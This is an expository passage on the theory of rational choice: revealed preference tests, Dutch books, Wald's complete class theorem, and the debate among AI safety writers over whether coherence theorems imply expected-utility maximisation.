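A longer list can hide contradictions that involve three or more purchases. *Who Is (More) Rational?* (Choi, Kariv and colleagues, 2013) states the test for these as follows. Basket A is *directly revealed preferred* to basket B if B cost no more than A when the agent bought A. A is *revealed preferred* to B if a chain of such comparisons leads from A to B. The Generalised Axiom of Revealed Preference, or GARP, requires that if A is revealed preferred to B, then A cost at least as much as B when the agent bought B. Otherwise the agent bought B when A was cheaper and at least as good.

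Afriat's theorem is that a finite list of purchases satisfies GARP if and only if there is a utility function, with more always better than less, that gives each purchase at least as much utility as anything else the buyer could afford at the time.

To see how such a function arises, suppose the buyer had chosen the cheaper basket each day: 1 apple and 4 oranges on Monday, and 4 apples and 1 orange on Tuesday. Each costs $6, and the other basket would have cost $9. Neither is revealed preferred to the other, so GARP holds. If *a* is the number of apples and *o* the number of oranges, one utility function that fits is

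*u* = the smaller of 2*a* + *o* and *a* + 2*o*.

At Monday's prices a basket costs 2*a* + *o* dollars, so nothing the buyer can afford for $6 has a utility above 6. Monday's purchase has a utility of exactly 6, so it is one of the best available. The same reasoning works on Tuesday, when a basket costs *a* + 2*o* dollars. Under this function, an extra unit of whichever fruit the buyer has less of is worth two of the other. So the exchange rate at each purchase matches that day's prices. Afriat's general construction also takes the smallest of several expressions, one for each purchase.

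The test assumes that the buyer's tastes stay the same. If the first buyer craved apples on Monday and was sick of them by Tuesday, their purchases would still violate GARP, but swapping the purchases would not have made the buyer better off.

A buyer can also pass the test too easily. For example, if prices never change and the buyer spends a different amount each day, no contradiction can appear. An informative test needs budgets that overlap in many ways.

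### Testing people with budgets

Choi and colleagues gave such a test to 1,182 adults from a panel designed to represent the Dutch-speaking population of the Netherlands. In each of 25 rounds, a participant divided points between two accounts. Points in the two accounts take the place of apples and oranges. The computer varied how many points were available and the rate at which a participant could exchange points in one account for points in the other. At the end, the computer picked one round and one of the two accounts at random, and the participant received €0.25 for each point in that account in that round.

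Few people satisfy GARP perfectly, so Choi and colleagues used an index, also due to Afriat, that measures how close they come. The index is the largest fraction by which we can multiply every budget to make the contradictions disappear. The first fruit buyer scores 6/9, or about 0.67. With $6 instead of $9, that buyer could only just have afforded the other basket each day, so the choices would be consistent with liking the two baskets equally.

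The Dutch participants scored 0.881 on average, so their budgets had to shrink by about 12% before their choices were consistent with one another. In an earlier laboratory experiment, 93 students and staff at the University of California, Berkeley, averaged 0.954, even though their test, with 50 budgets, was harder. In the Dutch sample, people with low incomes scored 3.3 percentage points lower than people with high incomes, and older people scored 5.1 points lower than younger ones.

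Choi and colleagues also found that households had 15–19% more wealth when the person in charge of their finances scored one standard deviation higher on the test, after controlling for income, education and other characteristics. They take this as evidence that the test measures an ability that matters outside the laboratory. The main estimate uses only 517 households and is fairly imprecise, but it hardly changed when they also controlled for earlier income. We can't conclude from this correlation that making someone's choices more consistent would make them richer.

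A person can also choose badly and still get a perfect score. Someone who always puts every point in the first account scores 1, even though this often means buying the more expensive points when both accounts are equally likely to pay out. To catch such mistakes, the researchers added a mirror image of each person's choices, with the two accounts swapped, and tested the combined list. The average score fell to 0.733. Even someone who passes the original test may not maximise expected utility, because GARP requires only a consistent ranking of the ways to divide the points.

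### Trades that people condemn

Yudkowsky took Robert and Johnny from an experiment on how people judge those who weigh lives against money. Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000), in *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, gave each of 228 participants one of eight versions of the story. In half of them, Robert could pay $1 million for Johnny's transplant or spend the money on other hospital needs, such as better equipment and salaries to attract good doctors. The psychologists call this a taboo trade-off, because it sets a sacred value against an ordinary one. In the other half, Robert had to choose whether Johnny or another sick boy would get the only available liver, which they call a tragic trade-off. The versions also differed in whether Robert decided quickly or after long thought, and in whether he saved Johnny.

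Participants rated the decision on several scales, which the researchers combined into a measure of outrage from 1 to 7. In the versions about money, the averages were:

| Robert's choice | Decided quickly | Decided after long thought |
|---|---|---|
| Other hospital needs | 5.14 | 5.71 |
| Johnny's transplant | 1.51 | 3.43 |

When Robert saved Johnny, thinking about it first more than doubled the outrage, to 3.43. In the versions with two boys, long thought reduced the outrage from 4.37 to 3.18. Yudkowsky overstates the result when he writes that most participants got angry at Robert for even considering the question, because 3.43 is below the middle of the scale and participants were hardly upset when he saved Johnny quickly. They were angriest at him for choosing the hospital's other needs.

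The experiment asked people to judge Robert, not to divide a budget themselves. Tetlock and colleagues point out that people who proclaim a value infinitely important may not act accordingly. So the results do not show that anyone's own trades are inconsistent, but they suggest why an administrator's might be. An administrator who wants to avoid outrage has a reason to pay for Johnny's liver without comparing it with anything, even if the dialysis machine would save more people. The story does not mention that better equipment can save lives.

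According to a later paper, *Thinking the unthinkable* (Tetlock, 2003), people often accept a taboo trade-off when it is presented as routine or tragic. If people accept a trade under one description but not another, no single exchange rate accounts for both responses. Sometimes people refuse to choose at all, a reaction that Lichtenstein, Gregory and Irwin (2007) studied in *What's bad is easy* with 22 potentially taboo scenarios. Robert could not avoid the trade-off by refusing, because the million dollars would still go to something.

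### Uneven spending on lives

Institutions often pay very different amounts to save a life. *Five-hundred life-saving interventions and their cost-effectiveness* (Tengs et al., 1995) collected cost estimates for 587 measures. The median cost of saving one year of life was $19,000 for medical measures, $48,000 for preventing injuries and $2.8 million for controlling toxic substances.

Tammy Tengs and John Graham, of the Harvard Center for Risk Analysis, then estimated how many years of life are lost because of this unevenness. They had national figures for 185 measures, and asked experts how many of the people who could benefit from each one were receiving it. Tengs summarised the results in a 1997 report for the NCPA, a US think tank. The measures cost $21.4 billion a year and saved about 592,000 years of life. Spending the same money on the most cost-effective measures would have saved about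 1,230,000.

In the better plan, the last year of life saved would cost about $600,000, the equivalent of 1/λ, and the plan would fund no measure with a higher marginal cost. The average cost would be about $17,000 per year of life. In actual spending, the price of a year of life varied widely. Screening and treating black newborns for sickle cell disease cost $236 per year of life saved, but a fifth of them were not screened. Controlling radioactive emissions at phosphorus plants cost $5.4 million per year of life. Moving $45,000 a year from the plants to the screening would have saved 192 years of life and lost about three days.

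Tengs and Graham's best-known figure is that better spending could save 60,200 more lives a year. The legal scholar Lisa Heinzerling disputed it in *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Misuse in the Debate over Regulatory Reform* (2002). She points out that 90 of the 185 measures were environmental controls, and that the US Environmental Protection Agency had never implemented 79 of them. Tengs testified that the study assumed no implementation for only 20 of the 185, so it must have treated at least 59 of those 79 as at least partly in place. If nobody was spending money on these controls, there was no money to move to other measures. Tengs replied that, according to the experts, some firms had adopted such controls voluntarily. Heinzerling found this implausible for measures that cost millions of dollars per life saved.

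This is a serious objection to the figure of 60,200, since the published study does not identify which measures it counted as implemented. The objection is weaker against the claim that spending was uneven. More than half of the potential gain came from medicine, where sickle cell screening at $236 per year of life was incomplete while heart transplants went ahead at $158,000.

A second objection is that environmental controls almost always protect ecosystems as well as people, as Heinzerling notes in *Reply to Dr. Tengs' Response* (2002). An agency that values rivers can pay more per human life saved for a rule that also cleans up a river without being inconsistent. Unequal prices per life show waste only when the options are alike in everything else the agency values.

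The same question arises in a current dispute in Britain. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) judges whether new medicines are good value for the National Health Service. It measures benefits in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). One QALY is a year in perfect health or an equivalent combination of length and quality of life. For years NICE generally accepted medicines that cost up to £20,000–£30,000 per QALY. In April, NICE (2026) announced that the range is now £25,000–£35,000.

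*Politicised Changes to the NICE Threshold Risk Making Cost-Effectiveness Analysis Performative* (Vallejo-Torres, Edney and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that the health service gains one QALY for roughly each extra £13,000 it spends on existing care. At that rate, a medicine that costs £35,000 per QALY displaces about 2.7 QALYs of other care for each one it provides. The paper also cites an estimate that the new drugs funded between 2000 and 2020 caused a net loss of about 1.25 million QALYs.

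If the health service cares only about health, it is in the same position as Robert when he buys the liver and turns down the dialysis machine. But the new range is also meant to support the pharmaceutical industry and the wider economy, according to NICE (2025). A government that values these aims enough could pay more for new medicines without being inconsistent. Vallejo-Torres and colleagues reply that the promised economic benefits are largely unsubstantiated.

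For medicines that treat ultra-rare diseases, NICE will accept £100,000–£300,000 per QALY. NICE says such medicines are difficult to develop and to test in very small groups of patients. That difficulty explains why the medicines cost more, but not why a year of health should be worth more to the health service. Paying the higher price fits a consistent set of values only if the health service places extra value on treating people with rare diseases, or on something else these medicines provide.

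## How trades under uncertainty connect exchange rates to expected utility

Robert knew how many lives each option would save, and Alice knew what fruit she would get. Most real trades are less certain. If agents can trade things they receive only when some event happens, their exchange rates look like probabilities.

### Apples if the coin lands heads

Suppose a ticket entitles its holder to one apple if a coin lands heads. Tickets are a resource because they can be added together and anyone who likes apples would rather have more tickets. An agent that values a ticket at 0.6 apples gives an apple on heads 60% of the weight it gives a guaranteed apple.

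Some bets are worth taking whatever weights an agent gives to the possible outcomes. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* describes someone who values an orange at 2 apples and a plum at half an apple, and who can trade 1 apple for a bet that gives an orange on heads and 3 plums on tails. Three plums are worth 1.5 apples, so the bet leaves the person better off either way. If tails gave only one plum, the person would be worse off on tails and would need weights to decide.

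Yudkowsky then asks what would be wrong with giving heads a weight of 60% and tails a weight of 70%. Suppose someone offers an agent with these weights 0.8 apples on heads and 0.8 apples on tails, in exchange for 1 apple. The agent values the offer at 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 1.04 apples and accepts, so it ends up with 0.8 apples however the coin lands.

An agent whose weights add up to less than 1 will refuse some sure gains. If its weights for heads, tails and anything else add up to 0.9, it values getting 1.1 apples whatever happens at only 0.99 apples, so it refuses to give up 1 apple for them. In general, an agent whose weights add up to *S* values getting *c* apples whatever happens at *S* × *c* apples. Unless *S* is 1, offering the agent *c* apples for 1 apple, with any *c* between 1 and 1/*S*, makes it accept a sure loss or refuse a sure gain.

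This argument assumes that the agent values a bet by multiplying each prize by a weight and adding the results. It shows what the weights must be like under that assumption, but not that every sensible agent values bets this way.

### Dutch books

In 1937 the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti used money in place of apples and defined a person's probability for an event as the price at which they would be equally willing to buy or sell a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens. A Dutch book is a set of bets that the person accepts at their own prices and that together lose the person money whatever happens.

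Dutch books can also exploit inconsistent prices for combinations of events. Suppose a bookmaker buys and sells three kinds of ticket on a football match that bad weather may prevent:

- The first costs 60 cents and pays $1 if the match goes ahead.
- The second costs 70 cents and pays $1 if the home team wins, with a refund if there is no match.
- The third costs 20 cents and pays $1 if the match goes ahead and the home team wins.

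The first two prices imply that the third should be 0.6 × 0.7, or 42 cents. At 20 cents, a customer can sell the bookmaker ten of each of the first two tickets, buy ten of the third, and make a profit in every case:

| | First ticket | Second ticket | Third ticket | Customer's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No match | +$6 | $0 | −$2 | $4 |
| Match, home team does not win | −$4 | +$7 | −$2 | $1 |
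| Match, home team wins | −$4 | −$3 | +$8 | $1 |

De Finetti proved that a person's prices rule out every Dutch book exactly when the prices obey the laws of probability. Nau and McCardle generalize this result in *Arbitrage, Rationality, and Equilibrium* (1991). They define a gamble as a list of payoffs, one for each state of the world, and call it acceptable if the agent would take it at any small stake an opponent chose. They also assume that an agent who accepts two gambles separately also accepts them together. It follows that some assignment of probabilities to the states gives every acceptable gamble an expected payoff of at least zero if and only if no combination of acceptable gambles loses money in every state.

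With two states, rain and no rain, we can see why by plotting each gamble as a point. The horizontal axis shows its payoff in rain, and the vertical axis shows its payoff in dry weather. The agent accepts any combination of acceptable gambles, so the acceptable gambles fill a wedge with its tip at the origin. Gambles that lose money in both states fill the bottom-left quarter of the plane. If the wedge stays out of that quarter, we can draw a straight line through the origin separating them. Nau (2025), in *Arbitrage and Rational Decisions*, describes this separation theorem as "where the numbers come from". The line's slope gives a weight for each state, and we can rescale the weights to add up to 1. With more states, a flat surface called a hyperplane replaces the line.

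One objection to de Finetti's definition is that no sane bookmaker buys and sells at the same price. Yudkowsky agrees that doing so would be a bad idea in practice, because better-informed customers would choose which side of the bet to take. But Nau and McCardle's theorem also covers an agent that buys a ticket only at 40 cents or less and sells it only at 50 cents or more. Such an agent can avoid every Dutch book, even though any probability from 40% to 50% fits its prices for that ticket. Avoiding a sure loss therefore does not require a single exchange rate.

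The assumption about combining gambles is reasonable only for small stakes, because betting prices, like Ben's rates for fruit, hold only at the margin. It is consistent to pay 50 cents for a ticket that pays $1 on heads but refuse to pay $50,000 for one that pays $100,000.

### Belief and need

The prices a person would accept for bets can obey the laws of probability and still differ from the probabilities that person believes. Suppose Carla sells ice cream and thinks there is a 50% chance of rain tomorrow. She will have $100 if it rains and $200 if it doesn't. Her utility is the natural logarithm of her wealth, so an extra dollar adds about 1/100 to her utility if it rains and about 1/200 if it doesn't.

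A ticket that pays $1 if it rains therefore adds ½ × 1/100 = 0.005 to Carla's expected utility. A ticket that pays $1 if it stays dry adds ½ × 1/200 = 0.0025. A certain dollar is worth as much as both tickets together, so the rain ticket is worth two thirds of a certain dollar and the dry ticket one third. She would pay 60 cents for a rain ticket, although she expects it to pay only 50 cents on average, because it pays when she most needs the money, which is also why people buy insurance.

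In general, if *p*(*s*) is the agent's probability for state *s*, *w*(*s*) is its wealth in that state and *u*′ is its marginal utility, meaning the extra utility per extra dollar, the price of a dollar in state *s* is

π(*s*) = *p*(*s*) × *u*′(*w*(*s*)) / *K*,

where *K* is the sum of *p* × *u*′ over all the states, which makes the prices add up to 1. Economists call these prices risk-neutral probabilities, because someone who cared only about average winnings and had these beliefs would consider the prices fair.

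Someone who sees only Carla's small bets cannot tell her apart from a person who will have the same wealth in any weather and thinks rain is twice as likely as no rain. Nau and McCardle cite a 1988 result by Joseph Kadane and Robert Winkler showing that virtually every method of measuring beliefs through transactions has this problem when the person's wealth depends on the event. This matters because the people whose probabilities we want often have a stake in what happens.

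Larger bets do not solve the problem unless we assume that money is equally useful in every state. Imagine a second ice cream seller who assigns probability 2/3 to rain and 1/3 to dry weather, but for whom any given amount of money has half as much utility when it rains. Since 2/3 × ½ = 1/3 × 1, this seller gives money in the two states equal weight, just as Carla does, and makes the same choices as Carla at every level of wealth. Nau explains that separating belief from utility requires a further axiom and the assumption that a person could experience the same outcome in the same way in any state of the world.

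Market prices depend on both the beliefs and the needs of different people. Suppose Carla meets an umbrella seller who shares her beliefs and her utility function but will have $200 if it rains and $100 if it doesn't. If Carla promises $50 in dry weather in return for $50 in rain, both will have $150 whatever the weather and will value a rain ticket at 50 cents. But if everyone in the town sells ice cream and has the same prospects as Carla, nobody gains by trading. A rain ticket then costs about 67 cents, even though everyone thinks the chance of rain is 50%.

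Nau (2001) concludes in *De Finetti was Right* that no numerical measure can separate belief from attitudes towards money, but that statistics, decision analysis and economics can use betting rates instead. This is convincing for pricing a small bet, because only the product of belief and marginal utility affects the price. It is less helpful to someone planning a picnic who wants Carla to tell them how likely rain is.

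### Four apples and four oranges

An agent can avoid every dominated option without having fixed exchange rates. Suppose a shop offers three baskets: 10 apples, 10 oranges, or 4 of each. None dominates another. But if an apple is worth *a* and an orange is worth *b*, the mixed basket is worth 4*a* + 4*b*, while the other two average 5*a* + 5*b*. At least one of those two must be worth more than 4*a* + 4*b*, so no fixed prices can explain choosing the mixed basket.

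Ben, who likes fruit salad and scores a basket by multiplying its number of apples by its number of oranges, does choose the mixed basket, which scores 16 while the others score 0. With 4 of each fruit, he would make small swaps at about one apple per orange, but that rate is a poor guide to a swap that would leave him with no oranges.

Suppose the shop adds a coin toss between the 10 apples and the 10 oranges. On average the coin toss gives 5 of each, which is more of both than the mixed basket has. But Ben would end up with only one kind of fruit, so he couldn't make a fruit salad and would score 0 either way. If he ranks lotteries by their expected score, he satisfies all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms and still chooses the mixed basket.

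The coin toss is better than the mixed basket only for an agent that cares about average amounts of fruit. Ben might care about average amounts if the shop repeated its offer for ten days and the fruit kept well. Choosing apples on five days and oranges on the other five would give him 50 of each, while the mixed basket would give him only 40. Similarly, Robert had a single price per life because most of his options were small compared with his budget.

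### Wald's complete class theorem

For an agent that maximises expected utility, the average that always matters is the average of utility itself. Abram Demski's *Complete Class* gives an example with two possible worlds and four actions, one of which all the others dominate. Suppose the other three are planting rice, millet or barley, and the worlds are a wet year and a dry one:

| Crop | Utility in a wet year | Utility in a dry year |
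|---|---|---|
| Rice | 10 | 1 |
| Millet | 1 | 10 |
| Barley | 2 | 2 |
| Coin toss between rice and millet | 5.5 | 5.5 |

No single crop dominates barley, but barley isn't the best choice for any probability of a wet year. If a wet year is at least as likely as a dry one, rice has an expected utility of at least 5.5, and otherwise millet does. Barley is a bad choice because the coin toss has a higher expected utility in both kinds of year. Ben could reject the average because his numbers counted fruit, but the farmer's numbers are already utilities, so an average of 5.5 is better than 2.

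The statistician Abraham Wald proved a general result of this kind in the mid-twentieth century. Yudkowsky calls it the real argument for expected utility, but says he does not know a simple demonstration. He uses the Allais choices, a pair of choices between gambles, to suggest the idea.

The theorem concerns decision rules, which specify what to do after each possible observation, such as a weather forecast. In its simplest form it assumes that there are finitely many states of the world, observations and actions. It also assumes that each state fixes the probability of each observation, that the agent has a utility for every action in every state, and that the agent can choose between rules at random. One rule dominates another if its expected utility is at least as high in every state and higher in at least one. A prior is an assignment of probabilities to the states before the agent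 observes anything. The theorem has two parts:

- If no available rule dominates a rule, then some prior makes that rule at least as good, in expected utility, as every other available rule.
- If a rule is best for a prior that gives every state a positive probability, then no available rule dominates it.

The second part is easy to prove, because a rule that did better in one state and no worse in the others would have a higher expected utility. The prior must give every state a positive probability, since a farmer who gives a wet year zero probability might choose a rule that does needlessly badly in wet years. Duanmu and Roy (2016), in *On Extended Admissible Procedures and their Nonstandard Bayes Risk*, state both parts for any finite set of states, provided the losses are finite.

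The proof of the first part resembles the proof of de Finetti's theorem. We can plot each rule as a point whose coordinates are its expected utilities in the different states. Because the agent can mix rules at random, every point on the line between two available rules is also available. If no rule dominates the agent's own, no available point improves on it. A hyperplane then separates the available points from the improvements, and it gives a weight for each state. None of the weights can be negative, because then a large enough improvement in that state would fall on the same side of the hyperplane as the available points. We can rescale the weights to add up to 1, which gives a prior under which the agent's rule is best.

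The weights are exchange rates between utility in one state and utility in another. Suppose we replace barley with potatoes, which have a utility of 7 in either kind of year. No mixture of rice and millet dominates potatoes, and potatoes are best when the probability of a wet year is between 1/3 and 2/3. A farmer who plants potatoes instead of rice gives up 3 units of utility in a wet year to gain 6 in a dry one, while a farmer who plants them instead of millet gives up 3 in a dry year to gain 6 in a wet one.

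The theorem also constrains how the farmer responds to evidence. Suppose a forecast is right 80% of the time in both wet and dry years. Planting rice after a wet forecast and millet after a dry one has an expected utility of 8.2 in either kind of year, so this rule dominates always planting potatoes. It is also the best rule for someone who starts with even odds of a wet year and raises that probability to 80% after a wet forecast.

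With infinitely many states, an undominated rule may not be best for any prior. According to Duanmu and Roy, such a rule is a limit of rules that are each best for some prior if certain regularity conditions hold. Under stricter conditions, it is best for an "improper" prior, whose weights add up to infinity. *Bayes with No Shame* (2026) requires, among other things, that the set of available rules be compact, which roughly means that it includes its own limits. The set is not compact if, for example, an agent can pay any price above zero but not zero itself, and every price it could pay is then dominated by a lower one. *Admissibility is Bayes optimality with infinitesimals* (2021) instead allows probabilities that are positive but smaller than any ordinary positive number. Every undominated rule is then best for some prior, as long as the agent can mix the available rules.

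Even in the finite case, the theorem does not imply that agents maximise expected utility according to their own beliefs. A farmer who is 99% sure of a dry year but plants rice has an expected utility of 1.09, compared with 9.91 for millet. But nothing dominates planting rice, because no other choice has a utility of 10 in a wet year. The theorem implies only that the farmer acts like someone with a suitable prior, in this case someone who expects rain.

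The theorem also starts from utilities, which an argument for having a utility function should not take for granted. *Complete Class* proposes deriving them by applying von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem within each state. It also sketches a way to use fewer axioms by treating the coin tosses as part of the world, so that violating independence means choosing a dominated option. But the agent must still start with a complete ranking in each state.

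### Do coherence theorems exist?

Writers on AI safety often call results like these coherence theorems. Thornley takes the term to mean a theorem stating that an agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies unless its preferences fit expected utility, and argues that there are none. His review of the usual candidates comes to this:

| Theorem | What it establishes | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
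| Von Neumann–Morgenstern, Savage, Bolker–Jeffrey | Preferences that satisfy certain axioms fit expected utility | Dominated strategies |
| Dutch book | Degrees of belief that break the laws of probability lead to acceptance of a sure loss | Constraints on preferences |
| Cox | Degrees of belief that satisfy certain axioms behave like probabilities | Dominated strategies and preferences |
| Complete class | An undominated rule is best for some prior | A reason for preferences to be complete and transitive |

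Thornley traces the mistake to a 2007 paper in which Omohundro claimed to derive expected utility from the absence of vulnerabilities but overlooked completeness. Money-pump arguments for completeness depend on assumptions about how agents choose over time, and Thornley describes a policy that lets an agent with preferential gaps avoid being money-pumped.

The AI safety researcher John Wentworth had already defended Yudkowsky's essay against critics of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. He argued that the critics had the wrong theorem in mind, because von Neumann and Morgenstern take probabilities as given, whereas the theorems that matter, such as Wald's and Savage's, derive them from the agent's choices. He summarised these theorems as showing that a system either acts like an expected utility maximiser or throws away resources. We learn what the system prefers by seeing what it spends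 resources to get. Thornley quotes Wentworth's summary as an example of the error.

Wentworth is right that an objection to taking probabilities as given does not affect theorems that derive them, but this does not answer Thornley. Savage's theorem derives probabilities and utilities from axioms about preferences, without mentioning resources, and Wald's assumes utilities from the start. Spending also does not reveal a complete ranking, because an agent that won't pay to swap a painting for a piano, or the reverse, may be indifferent between them or have a preferential gap.

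Part of the disagreement is about words, because plain-English summaries of theorems usually leave out some assumptions. If we add that the agent's preferences in each state are complete and transitive, the complete class theorem does link expected utility to avoiding dominated strategies, as Thornley accepts. One of Thornley's critics also offered a small theorem about an agent that has a price for every move between possible worlds. If no circular series of moves costs the agent money overall, its preferences contain no cycles. Thornley replied that this rules out cycles but does not establish expected utility. Assuming a price for every move also excludes gaps in the agent's preferences from the start.

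Wentworth bases the case for expected utility more on the number of different results that point towards it than on any one theorem, and he thinks the right coherence theorem is still undiscovered. His later *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* concerns an agent that values only the final state of a world where each action has a definite result, so the theorem can't show how the agent should weigh uncertain outcomes.

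### Which condition implies which

An agent that satisfies the four axioms for all lotteries over baskets of fruit also ranks the baskets consistently. A single utility function therefore explains all its trades, and if the function is smooth, it gives an exchange rate for small trades from any basket. But the axioms don't require these rates to be fixed, as Ben's choice of 4 apples and 4 oranges shows.

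Fixed exchange rates for fruit don't imply the axioms either. Suppose Dana always values an orange at 2 apples, however many of each she has, so she never loses fruit as Alice did. She values a lottery at the halfway point between its average and its worst outcome. She would rather have 3 apples for certain than a coin toss for 10 apples or nothing, because the coin toss, with an average of 5 and a worst outcome of 0, is worth only 2.5 to her. But she prefers a 25% chance of 10 apples, worth 1.25, to a 50% chance of 3 apples, worth 0.75. The second pair of lotteries is the first pair mixed half and half with getting nothing, so Dana violates independence.

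Dana would turn down the losing trade in Yudkowsky's apple bets. Suppose she will have fewer apples if a fair coin lands heads than if it lands tails. A ticket that pays one apple on heads raises her average by ½ and her worst outcome by 1, so it is worth ¾ of an apple to her. A tails ticket raises only the average and is worth ¼. These weights add up to 1, so she refuses to swap 1 apple for 0.8. If she would have fewer apples on tails, the weights are reversed. Nau describes agents whose betting rates change more smoothly than Dana's. They too have a definite rate for every small bet and can violate independence, for example because they dislike betting on events whose probabilities are vague.

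If an agent trades everything, including bets of any size, at one fixed set of rates, it values every bet at a weighted sum of its payoffs, with weights that add up to 1. It therefore maximises expected utility, and its utility function is the value of its fruit in apples. But such an agent would stake all its fruit on a coin toss that paid slightly better than even odds. The four axioms don't require this, because they allow each extra apple to add less utility than the last.

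## Why "it maximises something" says nothing until outcomes and resources are fixed

Every test so far has relied on a fixed description of the outcomes, such as toppings, holidays or baskets of fruit. If we can choose the description after seeing what an agent does, any behaviour maximises some utility function.

If the outcomes are toppings and money, the diner who pays a penny to swap mushroom for pineapple, pineapple for onion, and onion for mushroom has wasted the penny. But perhaps the diner cares about the whole evening, and their favourite is the one with exactly those three swaps. A utility function that gives that evening 1 and every other evening 0 fits everything they did. A rock maximises utility in the same sense if lying exactly where it lies scores 1 and anything else scores 0.

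The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah has pressed this objection with a general recipe. Let a history be everything that has happened so far, including the agent's own actions, and let a policy be a rule that gives the agent's next action after every possible history. For any policy, define

*U*(*h*, *a*) = 1 if the policy takes action *a* after history *h*, and 0 otherwise.

The policy scores 1 at every step, and no policy can score more. If an agent could live longer by departing from the policy once, it might collect a higher total, so the function should then give 0 forever after the first departure. Shah applies the recipe to a robot that twitches at random and to an agent that always takes the option labelled "A", and both get a utility function even though neither seems to want anything.

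Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem works for any set of outcomes, including whole histories. We only ever see one history happen, and no axiom forbids ranking that one first. AI Impacts accepts in *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) that every history of behaviour is consistent with having a utility function.

We can also excuse any behaviour by saying that the agent is indifferent between all outcomes, since nothing it does would then go against its preferences. Or we can invent beliefs for the agent. For example, we could say the diner thought that a fourth swap, which the waiter never offered, would bring a much better pizza.

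Grace (2021) replies that an agent is not coherent just because an outsider can rationalise what it does. If the diner only wants a good slice and hates wasting money, the utility function over evenings fits their behaviour but not their preferences. This reply works for people, who can tell us what they want, but is less useful when we have only behaviour as evidence.

### What money rules out

Wentworth answers by fixing the outcomes and measuring preferences with a resource. Suppose someone has $20 and an anchovy pizza. They pay $1 to swap it for pepperoni, $1 to swap that for mushroom, and $1 to get anchovy back. If each swap left them at least as well off as before, then by transitivity anchovy and $17 is at least as good as anchovy and $20. So if they prefer more money with the same topping, no utility function over toppings and money explains the swaps. As Wentworth admits, they may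 still have a utility function over histories of swaps, but we were testing for one over toppings and money. Shah agrees that the theorems have content once we add assumptions like these, but complains that people leave them out.

Wentworth calls the resource a measuring stick of utility. As with any resource, the agent must prefer having more of it, and it must be possible to add amounts of it. If the diner pays $3 for one swap and receives $1 for each of the other two, we have to add the amounts to see that they have lost $1. The argument also assumes that the agent does not care how it spends the resource. A diner who enjoys giving the waiter money may be happy to have $3 less.

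Money has diminishing returns, which limits what we can measure with it but does not affect the argument against circular swaps. Suppose someone's utility is the square root of their wealth in dollars, plus 1 if they have mushroom pizza instead of pepperoni. With $100, they would pay up to $19 for mushroom, because the square root of 81 is 9. With $10,000, they would pay up to $199. Mushroom adds 1 to their utility in both cases, so the amount they would pay is a poor measure of how much they like it. But they always prefer more money, so they would never pay for a series of swaps that returns them to the pizza they started with.

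A harder problem is how to recognise a resource. Wentworth infers what an agent prefers from what it spends resources to get, but something is a resource only if the agent prefers more of it. This circularity matters little when we study a hospital, because we already know that hospitals can use money. But Wentworth wants a theory that could find the agents in a simulated world with unfamiliar physics, where we don't already know what is valuable. This leaves open what program we could run on the simulation to list its resources.

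Energy is a natural guess for a resource, because it has so many uses. A bacterium searching for food has limited energy, so we could predict that it will not waste energy, and then check. Other cases are less clear. One reader asked about a person who has no money or contacts but understands the world so well that any project they start is likely to succeed. This understanding gives them power, but applying their understanding doesn't use it up, and it is hard to say what adding two amounts of understanding would mean.

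Wentworth's best guess is that resources are what connects otherwise separate decisions. For example, a family's choices about food and heating may affect each other only through the bank balance. Someone planning the heating doesn't need to know what the family ate, only how much money is left. Saving money on one decision leaves more freedom in the other, whatever the family wants. This is a promising way to identify resources without knowing an agent's goals, but it is only a sketch and assumes that we can tell what counts as a decision.

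### Values at the end

Wentworth and David Lorell later found a way to do without resources. *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* describes a deterministic Markov decision process. At each step the agent sees which of several states the world is in and chooses an action, and that state and the action together determine the next state. The agent cares only about the state at the final step, *T*.

An earlier state is then worth as much as the best final state the agent can still reach from it. If *V*(*S*, *t*) is the value of being in state *S* at time *t*,

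*V*(*S*, *t*) = the largest *V*(*S*′, *t* + 1) among the states *S*′ that the agent can reach in one step.

Wentworth illustrates this rule with a game in which a player has ten turns to change a number between 0 and 99, and only the final number counts. From 23, one turn can lead to 22, 23, 25 or 70. Suppose the player keeps a table of values, and next turn's entries for those numbers are 40, 55, 61 and 58. This turn's entry for 23 must then be 61, the largest of the four. The rule is the same whether the player wants a large number, a small one or a prime, so we can find mistakes in the table without knowing the goal.

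Wentworth concludes that a player who acts on a table that breaks the rule does not maximise any utility function over final numbers. This is too strong, because doubling all the entries for one turn breaks the rule but leaves every choice the same. The theorem avoids this problem because it is about the agent's choices and does not assume that the agent keeps a table.

For example, suppose a diner can keep their slice at each step or make one free swap: mushroom for pineapple, pineapple for onion, or onion for mushroom. The diner always swaps. For the last swap to be optimal whichever slice they hold, pineapple must be at least as good as mushroom, onion at least as good as pineapple, and mushroom at least as good as onion. So this policy is optimal only if all three have the same value, which means the diner doesn't care which slice they end up with.

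The theorem generalises this. A choice between two intermediate states counts as a choice between the final states that the policy goes on to reach from them. Each choice requires the chosen final state to be at least as good as the rejected one, and a circle of such requirements makes all the states in it equally good. If the circles link all the final states, the policy is optimal only for an agent that is indifferent between them. Otherwise, it is optimal for some values that are not all equal. To find such values, we group the final states that must be equally good, rank the groups in an order that agrees with the choices, and give better groups higher numbers.

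Suppose the rock is an agent that could move to any state at every step but always stays where it is. Whichever state it is in, it passes up all the others, so no state can be better than another. The agent still has a utility function over histories, but its only possible utility function over final states gives every state the same value.

The result does not depend on anyone exploiting the agent, so the objection that nobody in real life gets money-pumped does not apply. It also extends to nearly optimal agents. If no single choice loses the agent more than a small amount of value, any two final states that it chooses between inconsistently can differ in value only by about that amount.

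The theorem assumes that the agent cares only about the final outcome. If we can also reward earlier steps, we can make any policy optimal by giving a large enough reward to whatever it does next. Wentworth therefore thinks that we can learn little from consistency about agents with short-term aims, but a lot about agents that make long-term plans. The result still holds with rewards at a few intermediate steps, as long as there are long stretches without any.

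### When two paths lead to the same place

One objection from readers was that the theorem assumes what coherence theorems are supposed to prove, because it starts from an agent with values over outcomes. This is right if we want a proof that every sensible agent has a utility function. But the theorem can still serve as a test, because some policies fail it.

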